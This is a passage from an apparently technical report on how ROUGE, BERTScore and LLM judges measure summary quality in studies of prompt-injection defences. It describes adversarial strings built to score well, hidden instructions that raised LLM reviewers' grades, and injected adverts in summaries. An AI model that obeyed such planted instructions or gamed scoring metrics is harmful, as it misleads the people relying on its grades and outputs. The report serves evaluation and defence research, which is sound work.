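The non-summaries have the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores in the table. On both ROUGE-2 and BERTScore, they rank behind the three best summarisers but ahead of the other three. When Mu and Lim average the ranks on ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore, the non-summaries come second, behind SimCLS and ahead of BART. Adding more metrics of the same kind therefore doesn't guarantee that a bad output gets caught.

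The BERTScores of the six real systems also span only 0.024, so a change of 0.01 would be about 40% of the gap between the 2017 system and the 2021 one. Rescaling with a baseline of 0.83 would widen their range to about 0.20 to 0.34, but the non-summaries would score 0.28 and keep the same rank.

A string with no words in it averaged about 0.892, higher than any of the summarisers and well above the 0.83 baseline for unrelated sentences, so a useless output doesn't always score near the baseline. This could matter under prompt injection, because attacks sometimes make a model return encoded text and a defence might make it return almost nothing. ROUGE would score such outputs at about zero, but BERTScore might not, so a study that reports only BERTScore could miss a total failure. A high BERTScore with a ROUGE score near zero is a good reason to read the outputs.

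BERTScore can also leave out the end of a long summary, because its underlying model, BERT, reads at most 512 tokens. An advert at the end of a 700-word summary might have no effect on the score.

Any reader would recognise that Mu and Lim's strings are not summaries, and a simple filter for unusual characters would remove them. Mu and Lim also tried two grammar checks on 100 articles. An automatic grammar corrector gave the non-summaries the worst result of any system. The other check, which compares the grammatical relations in the output with those in the reference, gave them 0.168, higher than two real summarisers and just below BART's 0.170. Mu and Lim expect better checks to push attackers towards fluent but false sentences. Attacks that change an invoice amount already produce such sentences, although they are meant to mislead readers rather than to score well on the metric.

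More recent work has found similar problems in other automatic scores. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tests search systems and reward models, which grade a language model's answers during training, on texts altered to score well. It finds that a scoring model can seem more robust than it is if the attacker gets too few attempts, so a metric that passes a short test may still fail when the attacker can try more times.

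Unlike ROUGE and BERTScore, LLM judges can follow instructions in the text they grade, which makes them vulnerable to prompt injection. In *This is an Excellent Paper*, Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran about 40,000 grading trials with instructions hidden in the documents. The instructions had a negligible effect on most frontier models, but Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to long ones at the beginning or middle of longer papers. Older and smaller models such as GPT-4o mini were highly susceptible. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that the effect can depend strongly on the documents. With GPT-4o mini as the reviewer, injected text raised the scores of 96% of low-scoring papers from NeurIPS 2022, but only 26% of those from ICLR 2025.

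An injected instruction reaches the judge of an attacked summary only if the summary repeats it or the judge also receives the document. Either can happen, so it is worth using a judge that resists such instructions and keeping at least one metric that can't follow them.

### The four scores side by side

No prompt-injection study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and BERTScore together for clean and attacked summaries. Verma and Yadav's study of web pages, *Decoding Latent Attack Surfaces in LLMs* (2025), comes closest, but it uses only ROUGE-L and sentence embeddings. Studies without attacks do report all four, and they show where the scores can part ways. These results are from the financial study:

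| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus | 0.476 | 0.350 | 0.467 | 0.847 |
| BART | 0.453 | 0.317 | 0.440 | 0.852 |
| First 1,000 words of the report | 0.443 | 0.307 | 0.431 | 0.774 |
| LSA | 0.321 | 0.140 | 0.287 | 0.782 |

Copying the first 1,000 words scores more than twice as high on ROUGE-2 as LSA, an older statistical method that picks out important sentences, but LSA scores slightly higher on BERTScore. Pegasus scores higher than BART on all three versions of ROUGE and lower on BERTScore. Nobody rated these summaries by hand, so the table doesn't show which score is right. The three ROUGE scores agree throughout, and Zmandar and colleagues found them so highly correlated that they recommend reporting only one.

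They also propose combining ROUGE-2 and BERTScore in a single number, BRUGEscore, which is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$H=\frac{2RB}{R+B},\qquad \frac{\partial H/\partial R}{\partial H/\partial B}=\left(\frac{B}{R}\right)^2$$

Here R is ROUGE-2 and B is BERTScore. For T5, with scores of 0.374 and 0.910, a small change in ROUGE-2 changes BRUGEscore about six times as much as an equal change in BERTScore. For LSA, the ratio is 31. BERTScore also varies less than ROUGE-2, so it has almost no influence on the combined score, and BRUGEscore ranks all 13 systems in the same order as ROUGE-2 does. Anyone who used BRUGEscore to compare clean and attacked summaries would mostly be reporting ROUGE-2, and would miss the cases where ROUGE-2 and BERTScore disagree.

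## News summaries that people preferred and ROUGE marked down

ROUGE and BERTScore gave conflicting results for some of the financial summaries, but nobody had rated those by hand, so there was no way to know which score was right. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, collected readers' preferences as well as scores. Readers clearly preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of two systems trained on news datasets, but GPT-3's mostly scored lowest on ROUGE and BERTScore. The study involved no attacks or defences, so it is a close test of how the scores change when a summary's style changes and its quality doesn't fall.

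### Readers' choices and the scores

GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) received each article with an instruction to summarise it in a given number of sentences. BRIO, which was fine-tuned on pairs of articles and reference summaries, had the best published results on two standard datasets, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. T0 follows written instructions, as GPT-3 does, but its training included both datasets.

GPT-3 might have seen the standard test articles during training, so Goyal and colleagues used newer ones, 100 from CNN and 100 from the BBC, published in 2022. They recruited 60 raters for each source and gave each rater five articles, so three raters judged each article. The raters picked the best and worst summaries of each article, with ties allowed. They received no definition of quality and chose based on what they would want to see while browsing the web. The table gives the majority votes.

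| Articles | Choice | GPT-3 | BRIO | T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Best | 58% | 36% | 8% |
| CNN | Worst | 9% | 24% | 67% |
| BBC | Best | 57% | 20% | 30% |
| BBC | Worst | 15% | 56% | 29% |

GPT-3's lead over the next system is too large to be due to chance, but raters' preferences varied. All three raters agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles.

For the automatic scores, the researchers used 500 articles from each of four older test sets. XSum consists of BBC articles. BRIO had no version for Newsroom, so the table shows PEGASUS, another fine-tuned model, instead.

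| Test set | System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | BRIO | 0.385 | 0.171 | 0.314 | 0.864 |
| CNN | T0 | 0.351 | 0.138 | 0.285 | 0.859 |
| CNN | GPT-3 | 0.319 | 0.113 | 0.247 | 0.858 |
| DailyMail | BRIO | 0.493 | 0.248 | 0.392 | 0.871 |
| DailyMail | T0 | 0.430 | 0.190 | 0.340 | 0.863 |
| DailyMail | GPT-3 | 0.387 | 0.142 | 0.281 | 0.859 |
| XSum | BRIO | 0.497 | 0.260 | 0.410 | 0.901 |
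| XSum | T0 | 0.442 | 0.207 | 0.358 | 0.896 |
| XSum | GPT-3 | 0.288 | 0.076 | 0.206 | 0.869 |
| Newsroom | PEGASUS | 0.392 | 0.277 | 0.357 | 0.873 |
| Newsroom | T0 | 0.256 | 0.095 | 0.214 | 0.849 |
| Newsroom | GPT-3 | 0.274 | 0.107 | 0.222 | 0.859 |

BERTScore matches words by similarity, but this did almost nothing to reduce GPT-3's penalty for writing differently, assuming unrelated text scores about 0.83, as it does with the large RoBERTa model. GPT-3's margin over that baseline is 18% smaller than BRIO's on CNN and 45% smaller on XSum, close to the 17% and 42% gaps in ROUGE-1. The raw BERTScore gaps look small, at 0.006 on CNN and 0.032 on XSum, because both systems' scores include the baseline.

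The sharpest reversal is on BBC news, where BRIO has the highest scores and the most votes for worst summary. This is partly because the inputs differed. XSum uses the first sentence of each article as the reference and gives the model only the rest, but BRIO summarized complete articles for the raters. On about 30% of them, its first output was obviously broken, for example "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus". The researchers substituted a better candidate where they could find one. Otherwise they removed the first sentence and ran BRIO again, which often produced factual errors. Raters who put BRIO last often cited misleading or incorrect information in its summaries.

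The comparison is also limited because the readers rated different articles from those used to compute the metrics. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) reduces this concern by using the standard datasets for both. On CNN/DailyMail, its raters scored an instruction-tuned GPT-3 at 4.60 out of 5 for relevance and BRIO at 4.40, but the fine-tuned models still had higher ROUGE-L scores.

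### How training on a dataset raises overlap

A fine-tuned system learns to imitate the references in its dataset, including their length, phrasing and amount of copying. Goyal and colleagues measured copying by the share of word pairs in a summary that don't occur in the article, so a higher share means less copying. BRIO's share rises from 36% on CNN to 61% on the BBC, following the references, whose share rises from 54% on CNN to 82% on XSum, a dataset of BBC articles. GPT-3's share is 41% on CNN and 42% on the BBC. The only style instruction in its prompt was the number of sentences, so it wrote in much the same way for both.

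Newsroom is the only one of the four datasets that T0 wasn't trained on, and the only one where GPT-3 scores higher than T0. T0 therefore probably leads on the other three because it was trained on summaries in the same style as their references.

Length partly explains why GPT-3 scored lower than BRIO. GPT-3's one-sentence BBC summaries averaged 28 words, compared with 20 for BRIO and 23 for the XSum references. Given the ROUGE-1 scores, these lengths imply about 10.8 matching words per summary for BRIO and 7.3 for GPT-3. If GPT-3 had matched as many words as BRIO, its greater length would still have lowered its score to 21.6/50.9 = 0.42. Length therefore accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.21 gap on XSum, and different wording accounts for the rest. On CNN, the same calculation attributes about half of the 0.07 gap to length. These estimates are rough because the lengths come from the 2022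 articles and the scores from the older ones.

The gap on XSum is larger than the fall in GPT-4's score, from 0.38 to about 0.23, with the defences in Open-Prompt-Injection. A difference in style can evidently produce a fall of that size, though the summaries GPT-4 wrote with the defences may still have been worse than those it wrote without them.

Measures that compare a summary with its article instead of a reference were also unreliable on GPT-3's summaries. On CNN articles, DAE, which checks whether the article implies the summary's claims, scored GPT-3 at 0.67 and BRIO at 0.76, even though Goyal and colleagues rarely found factual errors in GPT-3's summaries. They noticed that systems generally scored lower when they used more wording that wasn't in the article. A defence that leads a model to copy less could therefore lower an entailment score as well as ROUGE.

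### References that readers rate below the outputs

The reference summaries are often poor. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues took 100 articles from each dataset and had three raters judge every summary of each article. Faithfulness is the share of judgements in which a rater found the summary true to its article, and relevance is rated from 1 to 5.

| Summaries | CNN/DailyMail: faithfulness | CNN/DailyMail: relevance | XSum: faithfulness | XSum: relevance |
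|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset references | 0.84 | 3.94 | 0.37 | 3.00 |
| BRIO | 0.94 | 4.40 | 0.58 | 3.89 |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.97 | 4.28 |

The low faithfulness on XSum is partly due to its design. It uses each article's opening sentence as the reference summary and removes it from the article, so a fact that appears only in that sentence has no support in the remaining text. The CNN/DailyMail references are bullet points from the two websites, joined together. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) found that some of these references advertised other articles, including one that ends with "click here for the latest manchester united news". Their experts rated the references below the article's first three sentences on all four qualities, including coherence, where the references scored 3.26 and the first three sentences 4.16.

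BIPIA's summarisation task also uses XSum, so a model raises its ROUGE-1 recall by reproducing words from reference summaries that raters mostly found unfaithful. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues put five XSum references in the prompt as examples, the faithfulness of GPT-3's summaries fell from 0.97 to 0.77. A defence that trains on reference summaries or adds them to the prompt might therefore raise ROUGE while making the summaries worse.

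Bad references can even reverse the meaning of a score. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. If P pairs of systems are in the same order in both rankings and Q pairs are in opposite orders, then without ties

$$\tau=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q},\qquad \text{share of pairs in the same order}=\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

On XSum, τ between ROUGE-L and rated faithfulness is −0.27, so ROUGE-L orders only about 37% of the pairs correctly, fewer than the 50% expected by chance. On CNN/DailyMail, where the references are better, τ is 0.54 for faithfulness and 0.72 for relevance. BERTScore's τ values are within 0.04 of ROUGE-L's.

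To test whether the original references were the problem, the researchers paid six freelance writers for new summaries of about 50 words. Raters judged 93% of a sample of these summaries faithful. When the new summaries were used as references, the correlation between ROUGE-L and faithfulness on XSum became clearly positive.

Even with better references, ROUGE scores would still depend on style, because good writers summarise the same article differently. *References Matter* (2025) scores human summaries against other people's summaries of the same text, and the average ROUGE-L on CNN/DailyMail news articles is only 0.29. GPT-3 scored close to that, with 0.25 on CNN and 0.28 on DailyMail. BRIO scored 0.31 and 0.39, so by this measure its summaries were closer to the references than one person's summary usually is to another's. The comparison is approximate because crowd workers wrote most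 of the human summaries, but it suggests that GPT-3's low scores are not unusual.

### Agreement about systems and about single summaries

Researchers can use human ratings to test whether a metric ranks systems correctly or whether it ranks individual summaries correctly. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (2021) defines a correlation for each. The system-level correlation compares the systems' average metric scores with their average human ratings. The summary-level correlation compares the scores and ratings of different summaries of the same document, then averages the result over documents.

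A metric can compare systems reliably even if it is unreliable on single summaries. Suppose one system deserves an average score 0.05 higher than another's, and the difference on a single article has a standard deviation of 0.14. The better system then scores higher on about 64% of articles. Over 100 articles, the standard error of the average difference is 0.014, so the better system almost certainly has the higher average. But averaging removes only random variation. If a system's style lowers its score by 0.07 on every summary, its average over 10,000 articles will still be 0.07 too low.

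Fabbri and colleagues compared how metrics and experts rated 16 summarization models on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. They computed the metrics with 11 reference summaries per article, far more than most prompt injection studies have.

| Metric | Coherence | Consistency with the article | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
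| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| Length of the summary | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Summary length agrees with the consistency ratings better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore F1 does. With 16 systems, τ between two unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.19 around zero, so small differences in the table mean little. ROUGE's relatively good results on consistency may also depend on the models, most of which copied heavily from the article.

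*Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) looked at how the agreement depends on the gap between two systems' scores. The average published improvement on CNN/DailyMail was only 0.005 in ROUGE-1, so the table includes results for pairs of systems whose scores differ by no more than that. REALSumm is another set of human judgements, covering 25 systems.

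| Metric and ratings | Pairs compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE, SummEval | All | 0.45 | 73% |
| ROUGE, SummEval | Less than 0.005 apart | 0.08 | 54% |
| ROUGE, REALSumm | All | 0.73 | 87% |
| ROUGE, REALSumm | Less than 0.005 apart | 0.00 | 50% |
| BERTScore, SummEval | All | 0.77 | 89% |
| BERTScore, SummEval | Closest fifth | 0.42 | 71% |

Most of ROUGE's agreement with people comes from easy pairs of systems, whose scores are further apart. Deutsch and colleagues write that ROUGE ranks systems correctly when the gap is 0.05 to 0.10, but that very small gaps are almost no help in predicting which system people would prefer. The evidence on small gaps is thin, though. SummEval has about 24 such pairs, and a τ of 0.08 means that ROUGE ranked roughly 13 of them correctly and 11 incorrectly.

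Even the overall correlations are uncertain. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between BERTScore and relevance on SummEval, while Deutsch and colleagues found 0.77. Deutsch and colleagues used different references and scored the systems on all 11,490 test articles instead of only the 100 that people had rated. They also found that rankings from two random samples of about 100 documents typically agree with a τ of only 0.6 to 0.8. The summarisation scores in Open-Prompt-Injection and the ROUGE-L scores in PIArena also come from samples of 100 documents, so a close ranking of defences could change with another sample.

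Large gaps were reliable in SummEval because its systems had trained on CNN/DailyMail and absorbed much the same style, but in the GPT-3 study, gaps of 0.07 to 0.20 in ROUGE-L favoured the system that readers liked less. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues found both patterns in one study. When they compared large language models only with each other, a gap of more than 0.05 in ROUGE-L usually went with better human ratings. When they compared language models with fine-tuned systems, ROUGE-L favoured the fine-tuned ones regardless of the human ratings. In a study of defences, a gap of 0.05 is therefore good evidence of lower quality only if the defended and undefended models write in a similar style.

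### What studies of newer models find

*References Matter* covers GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and two small open models. Three students rated the models' summaries of 48 texts in 12 genres, mixed with human summaries. Claude 3.5 scored slightly higher than the human writers on coherence (4.75 against 4.54) and level with them on consistency. For single summaries, the metrics correlated weakly or not at all with the ratings, and generally less than they did for the older systems in SummEval. Adding references improved the correlation for the older systems but not for the language models.

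Part of the reason may be that the newer summaries are all good, which leaves little difference in quality for a metric to detect. The choice of reference then has a relatively large effect. With a single reference per article, swapping one human summary for another often changed how ROUGE ranked the systems. On SummEval, one version of ROUGE needed five to ten references to produce rankings as stable as BERTScore's with one. In the test with 12 genres, however, BERTScore's rankings were unstable too.

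These models date from 2024, and models from 2026 could give different results. But more capable models alone wouldn't solve the problem, because it comes from comparing a good summary with a single reference summary written by one person.

The news results may not apply to long documents. *LLM-ReSum* reports a τ of 0.55 for ROUGE-L on SummEval, but −0.46 for BERTScore on government reports, for both accuracy and coverage. It describes its approach as reference-free, so it may have compared summaries with the source documents. That would help explain why its ROUGE-L value is so much higher than those of Fabbri and colleagues. The government results come from only 17 documents and mostly older models, but they are still a reason for caution about PIArena's scores on GovReport. In *LLM-ReSum*'s patent summaries, models that copied long passages had high ROUGE scores and low ratings for clarity.

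The disagreement extends beyond news to summaries of computer code. *Prompt-Driven Code Summarization* (2026), a review, cites a study in which people judged messages by language models the best in 78% of cases, ahead of those by human programmers. It also notes that a new prompt can improve summaries in readers' judgment while traditional metrics barely change. ROUGE scores can therefore stay steady when quality improves as well as when it declines.

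LLM judges agree with people more than older metrics do, but their agreement is still low to moderate and varies a lot between methods, according to *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of such comparisons.

### The case for keeping ROUGE

*A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) recommends ROUGE for summaries where the references have a specific length and style and contain specific terms. Some prompt injection experiments come close to this. If a defence only removes suspicious text from the document, the model and prompt stay the same, so the style of the summary should change little. A substantial fall in ROUGE on clean documents would suggest that the defence had removed something important. This inference is weaker for a defence that fine-tunes the model or adds warnings to the prompt, because either can change how the model writes.

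ROUGE also detects collapse, because refusals, error messages and encoded text score near zero whatever the reference's style. But in the average score, a collapse can look like a change of style. If GPT-3's score on CNN is 0.32 and one summary in five collapses, the average falls by 0.06, about the difference between BRIO and GPT-3. Individual scores can be used to distinguish the two, since a change of style lowers many scores a little, while a collapse lowers some to almost zero.

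The strongest reason to keep ROUGE in this field is that, unlike an LLM judge, it can't follow instructions in the text it scores. If an attacker adds a demand for full marks to a summary, F1 falls and recall doesn't change, as with the advert in the harbour-bridge example. BERTScore uses a language model only to turn the words into vectors. The demand may slightly shift the vectors of nearby words, but the model never produces an answer that the demand could influence. An attacker can still fool both metrics with strings built to score well, as Mu and Lim did, but that takes more work than asking for a good grade.

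## Telling a change of style from a loss of quality after a defence

Suppose a defence lowers a summariser's average ROUGE-1 F1 on clean documents from 0.40 to 0.31. A change of style alone could cause a drop that large, as GPT-3's news summaries show. But the summaries may also have lost facts, or the system may now refuse some documents. A researcher can separate these causes with a few extra sets of outputs and some checks, most of which take little effort.

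The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary defence that adds a warning to the prompt. It has 200 documents, each with a 60-word reference summary.

### Five sets of outputs

| Outputs | Mean ROUGE-1 F1 | Refusals | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, clean | 0.400 | 0 | – |
| Undefended, clean, second run | 0.396 | 0 | – |
| Defended, clean | 0.313 | 10 | – |
| Undefended, attacked | 0.333 | 0 | 60% |
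| Defended, attacked | 0.302 | 16 | 5% |

The second undefended run gives the clean-against-clean baseline. Its mean differs from the first run's by only 0.004, so the 0.087 fall with the defence is well outside normal variation.

Comparing the two attacked sets is misleading because ROUGE-1 is higher without the defence than with it, even though 60% of the undefended outputs carry out the injected task. Most of these outputs contain a full summary and a 20-word advert, and the advert lowers F1 only from 48/120 = 0.40 to 48/140 = 0.34. The change of style caused by the defence lowers F1 more than the advert does.

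Comparing defended outputs with and without an attack is more useful because their style is the same. Their scores differ by 0.011, and six extra refusals account for most of that difference.

### One program for every score

The researcher should score all five sets with the same ROUGE program and settings. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than 2,000 publications that used ROUGE and found that most of the reported scores could not be reproduced because the papers left out important settings. Many papers also used faulty software that produced wrong scores.

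Programs without errors can disagree too, because they prepare the text differently. Some reduce words to their stems before counting matches. Without stemming, "council approves repair" shares one word of three with "council approved repairs", for an F1 of 0.33. With stemming, all three match and F1 is 1.00. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for scientific citation texts, reports that switching from Hugging Face's implementation to another package raised ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L by about 0.03. This was mainly because the other package stems words by default.

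A difference of 0.03 is about a third of the fall in the invented example, so taking the undefended score from a published paper and computing only the defended one could make a sizeable loss appear or hide a real one. Running the original model doesn't always reproduce the published score. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) reports that only one published result could be reproduced to within 0.005, even though some of the model weights were public.

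### The share of utility kept

A fall from 0.400 to 0.313 is hard to interpret without knowing what a useless summary would score. If u is the undefended clean score, d the defended clean score and b the floor, then

$$\text{share of utility kept}=\frac{d-b}{u-b}$$

The result depends heavily on what the researcher uses as the floor:

| Floor | Floor score | Share kept |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.00 | 78% |
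| A standard refusal | 0.02 | 77% |
| Undefended summaries scored against other documents' references | 0.18 | 60% |
| Random sentences from the same document | 0.28 | 28% |

The fall of 0.087 is the same in every row, but a higher floor makes it a larger share of the available range. A floor of zero counts overlap from common words as utility. Setting the floor at the score summaries get against the wrong references removes that overlap and leaves what a summary gains from being about the right document. Random sentences from the document already have the right topic and some of the right names, so they set a stricter standard.

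Published baseline scores can differ by as much as the floors in this table do. On one dataset in *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization*, using an article's first three sentences as the summary scored about 0.12 to 0.13 lower on ROUGE-1 than two other simple methods. In the invented example, raising the floor from 0.15 to 0.28 would lower the share kept from 65% to 28%.

The floor can also depend on length. Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length*, found that ROUGE F1 varies non-linearly with length. They normalise each system's score by that of a random system with the same average output length. Here, the defended and undefended systems would each need their own floor. If random sentences score 0.28 at the undefended length and 0.29 at the defended length, the share kept is (0.313 − 0.29)/(0.400 − 0.28) = 19%, instead of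 the 28% given by a floor of 0.28 for both. A change of 0.01 in one floor has this large an effect because the scores are already close to it.

Mismatched references are probably the best default floor because they need no new outputs. The raw scores should still appear beside the percentage so that readers can recalculate it with another floor. The remaining checks are meant to show whether the lost 40% was quality or style, which none of the floors can do.

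### Refusals, length and opening phrases

The first check is to count refusals, including empty outputs, and leave them out of the average. The defended system refused ten of the 200 clean documents, or 5%. Its summaries of the other 190 average 0.329, so refusals account for 0.016 of the fall. The undefended average should cover the same 190 documents, in case the refused ones were unusually easy or hard. In this example it is still 0.400.

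*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) measures a detector's utility by the share of clean inputs it flags. PromptGuard flagged 89% of the clean samples from Open-Prompt-Injection, but PIArena's results imply that it rejected only about 8% of clean Dolly documents. The studies may have used different versions of the detector, but the gap is too large to assume that a refusal rate from one dataset applies to another.

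The next check is to report length, precision and recall separately. The table gives averages for the 190 answered documents. For simplicity, the scores are calculated as if every summary matched those averages.

| Outputs | Words | Matches | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 60 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| Defended | 80 | 23 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.329 |
| Defended, opening removed | 68 | 22 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.344 |
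| Undefended model in the defended style | 68 | 22.4 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.350 |

Precision falls by 0.11 and recall by only 0.02, so most of the fall in F1 comes from longer outputs.

F1 alone can also hide a change in length. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) describes two news summarisers with nearly the same ROUGE-1 F1, although one writes summaries about 40% longer than the other. This can happen because, when F1 is 0.40, adding or deleting words leaves it unchanged if one in five of those words matches the reference. Readers might well prefer the shorter summaries, so the paper recommends treating length as a separate aspect of quality.

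Longer outputs can even raise F1. *Discrete Optimization for Unsupervised Sentence Summarization with Word-Level Extraction* (2020) tested a baseline that copies the first words of the text as a headline. ROUGE-1 F1 peaked at about 18 words, 0.042 higher than at the usual eight. The paper recommends comparing systems only when their outputs are similar in length, which would rule out a direct comparison between the 60-word and 80-word summaries here.

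The third check removes fixed opening phrases. The imaginary system begins every summary with "Here is a summary of the document, ignoring any instructions it contains." Deleting these 12 words removes one match and raises F1 to 0.344. The researcher should compile the list of phrases from separate documents and apply it to all five sets. The attack check still needs the unedited outputs, because an injection could imitate an opening phrase.

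### A control for style

After these corrections, the defended summaries still score 0.056 lower than the undefended ones, possibly because of their wording and format. If the defended model writes bullet points where the undefended model writes a paragraph, the control is to ask the undefended model for bullet points of the same length, without the security warning or any mention of attacks.

Here the control scores 0.350, which is 0.050 lower than the same model's usual summaries. The whole fall then breaks down as follows:

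| Source | Fall in ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|
| Refusals | 0.016 |
| Opening sentence | 0.015 |
| Format and wording reproduced by the control | 0.050 |
| Unexplained | 0.006 |

With the mismatched-reference floor, the defence keeps (0.344 − 0.18)/(0.350 − 0.18) = 96% of utility on the documents it answers, compared with 60% before the corrections. The 5% refusal rate should be reported with that figure. The choice of floor also matters less after the corrections, since the result is 98% with a floor of zero and 91% with a floor based on random sentences.

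The control is convincing only if its outputs resemble the defended ones, so the researcher should compare their length, format and amount of copying from the document. Style can be hard to describe in a prompt, especially when the defence fine-tunes the model, so it may work better to show the undefended model a few defended summaries of other documents. The researcher can also ask the defended model to write in the original style. It may not follow the request well, but if its score recovers, that is good evidence that style caused the fall.

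A matching score doesn't prove that the summaries are equally good. Bullet points might omit explanations that a paragraph would include. The control would then have lost content too, and the comparison wouldn't show the loss.

### Facts and differences between documents

To check for this possibility, the researcher chooses five essential facts per document before looking at any outputs, then counts how many appear correctly in the summaries. Of the 950 facts for the 190 documents, 836 (88%) appear correctly in the undefended summaries, 817 (86%) in the control and 812 (85%) in the defended summaries. The format may therefore cause a small loss of content, but the defence adds almost nothing to that loss. The researcher needs to count false statements separately, because a summary can include all five facts correctly and still contain an invented one.

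The last step is to test whether the unexplained 0.006 could be due to chance. For each document i, let d_i be the defended score with the opening removed and c_i the control's score. The average difference is

$$\bar D=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(d_i-c_i)$$

A bootstrap estimates how much this average depends on the particular documents. It draws 190 documents at random from the 190, with replacement, so some occur more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the average difference, then repeats both steps, perhaps 2,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval.

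If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.08, the interval runs from about −0.017 to 0.005. It includes zero, so the results don't establish a loss, but they also don't rule out a fall of 0.017, which would be 10% of the gap between the control and the mismatched-reference floor. The researcher should decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable. These results would support a claim that the defence lowers the score by less than 0.02, but not a claim that it does so by less than 0.01.

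Comparing scores document by document accounts for some documents being harder for every system. If the scores in each set have a standard deviation of 0.12, treating the two sets as unrelated would make the confidence interval about twice as wide. Pairing also keeps each document's reference the same on both sides. *References Matter* finds that the choice of reference often changes scores by more than the difference between leading models, so changing it could hide a small effect. If the model's word choice is random, several runs per document are better than one, and the bootstrap should draw all of a document's runs together.

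The individual differences are worth plotting as well, since three summaries out of 190 that dropped by 0.38 could account for the whole 0.006.

### Absolute scores and win rates

Some researchers would not use ROUGE to measure utility at all. A common alternative is the win rate, the share of prompts on which an LLM judge prefers the defended model's response to that of a reference model. Jia and colleagues argue that win rates are not enough. They want studies to report absolute utility as well:

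$$\text{absolute utility}=\frac{1}{|PR|}\sum_{(p,r)\in PR}\mathcal U\big(f(p),r\big)$$

Here PR is a set of prompts p with correct responses r, f is the model, and 𝒰 is a measure suited to the task. The suggested measures are accuracy for classification and ROUGE-1 for summarisation.

Jia and colleagues are concerned that two models can have similar win rates while both do the task badly, particularly if the reference model is weak. StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that fine-tune the model to ignore injected instructions, were originally compared with an old OpenAI model, davinci003. Their win rates were close to those of the undefended models, which seemed to show that the defences preserved utility. Jia and colleagues instead used the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference and also measured absolute utility on two benchmarks, one of which, MMLU-PI, consists of multiple-choice questions.

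| Model | Win rate against the undefended model | Open-Prompt-Injection | MMLU-PI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | – | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| StruQ | 21.6% | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SecAlign | 36.4% | 0.48 | 0.34 |

Both measures show a loss, so the original problem seems to have come more from the weak reference model than from the win rate itself. But they differ on which defence does more harm. SecAlign has the better win rate, while StruQ scores higher on Open-Prompt-Injection.

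These averages don't show whether the defences made summaries worse, because summarisation is only one of seven equally weighted tasks in Open-Prompt-Injection. A fall in ROUGE-1 from 0.38 to 0.23, like GPT-4's, would lower the average by only 0.02, so a change in summary style can't explain losses of 0.11 and 0.17. Scores on multiple-choice questions don't depend on word overlap with a reference summary, and they fell too, which also suggests that the defences did some real damage.

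Measuring a loss of quality also requires the model's score without the defence. Jia and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI trained to give some instructions priority over others, "maintains utility" because it scores 0.71 and 0.73 on the two benchmarks. Without scores from the same model before that training, we can tell that it performs fairly well, but not how much performance it kept.

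The label "absolute utility" also overstates what ROUGE-1 measures. Reiter found ROUGE a poor predictor of usefulness in a student project, and the little earlier research he knew of found no good correlation between ROUGE and how well summaries helped people with a task. ROUGE-1 is absolute in that it doesn't depend on a second model's output, but it still depends on how one person worded the reference summary.

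### Grading on a scale from 0 to 3

Datta and colleagues score responses on BIPIA with a rubric instead of ROUGE. The judge gives 3 points for a full and correct response and 2 for correctly recognising that the document has too little information. A response gets 1 if it is partial or if it also acknowledges or answers the injected task. An entirely off-task response gets 0.

A summary that warns the reader about a suspicious instruction could therefore get only 1, although many users would want that warning.

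The points for abstaining can make a cautious system look good. A model that always abstained would score 2/3, or 67%, if the judge accepted every abstention as appropriate. Datta and colleagues' defence scores 69% on summarisation, so the average alone doesn't show that it produces useful summaries. Publishing how many responses got each grade would show whether it does.

They also report win rates and grades on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, with a scale from 0 to 2. Both measures are percentages, but they can disagree sharply even without an attack:

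| Model and defence | Win rate against an old OpenAI model | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, none | 93.9 | 95.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, their defence | 93.9 | 90.9 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, none | 98.2 | 94.5 |
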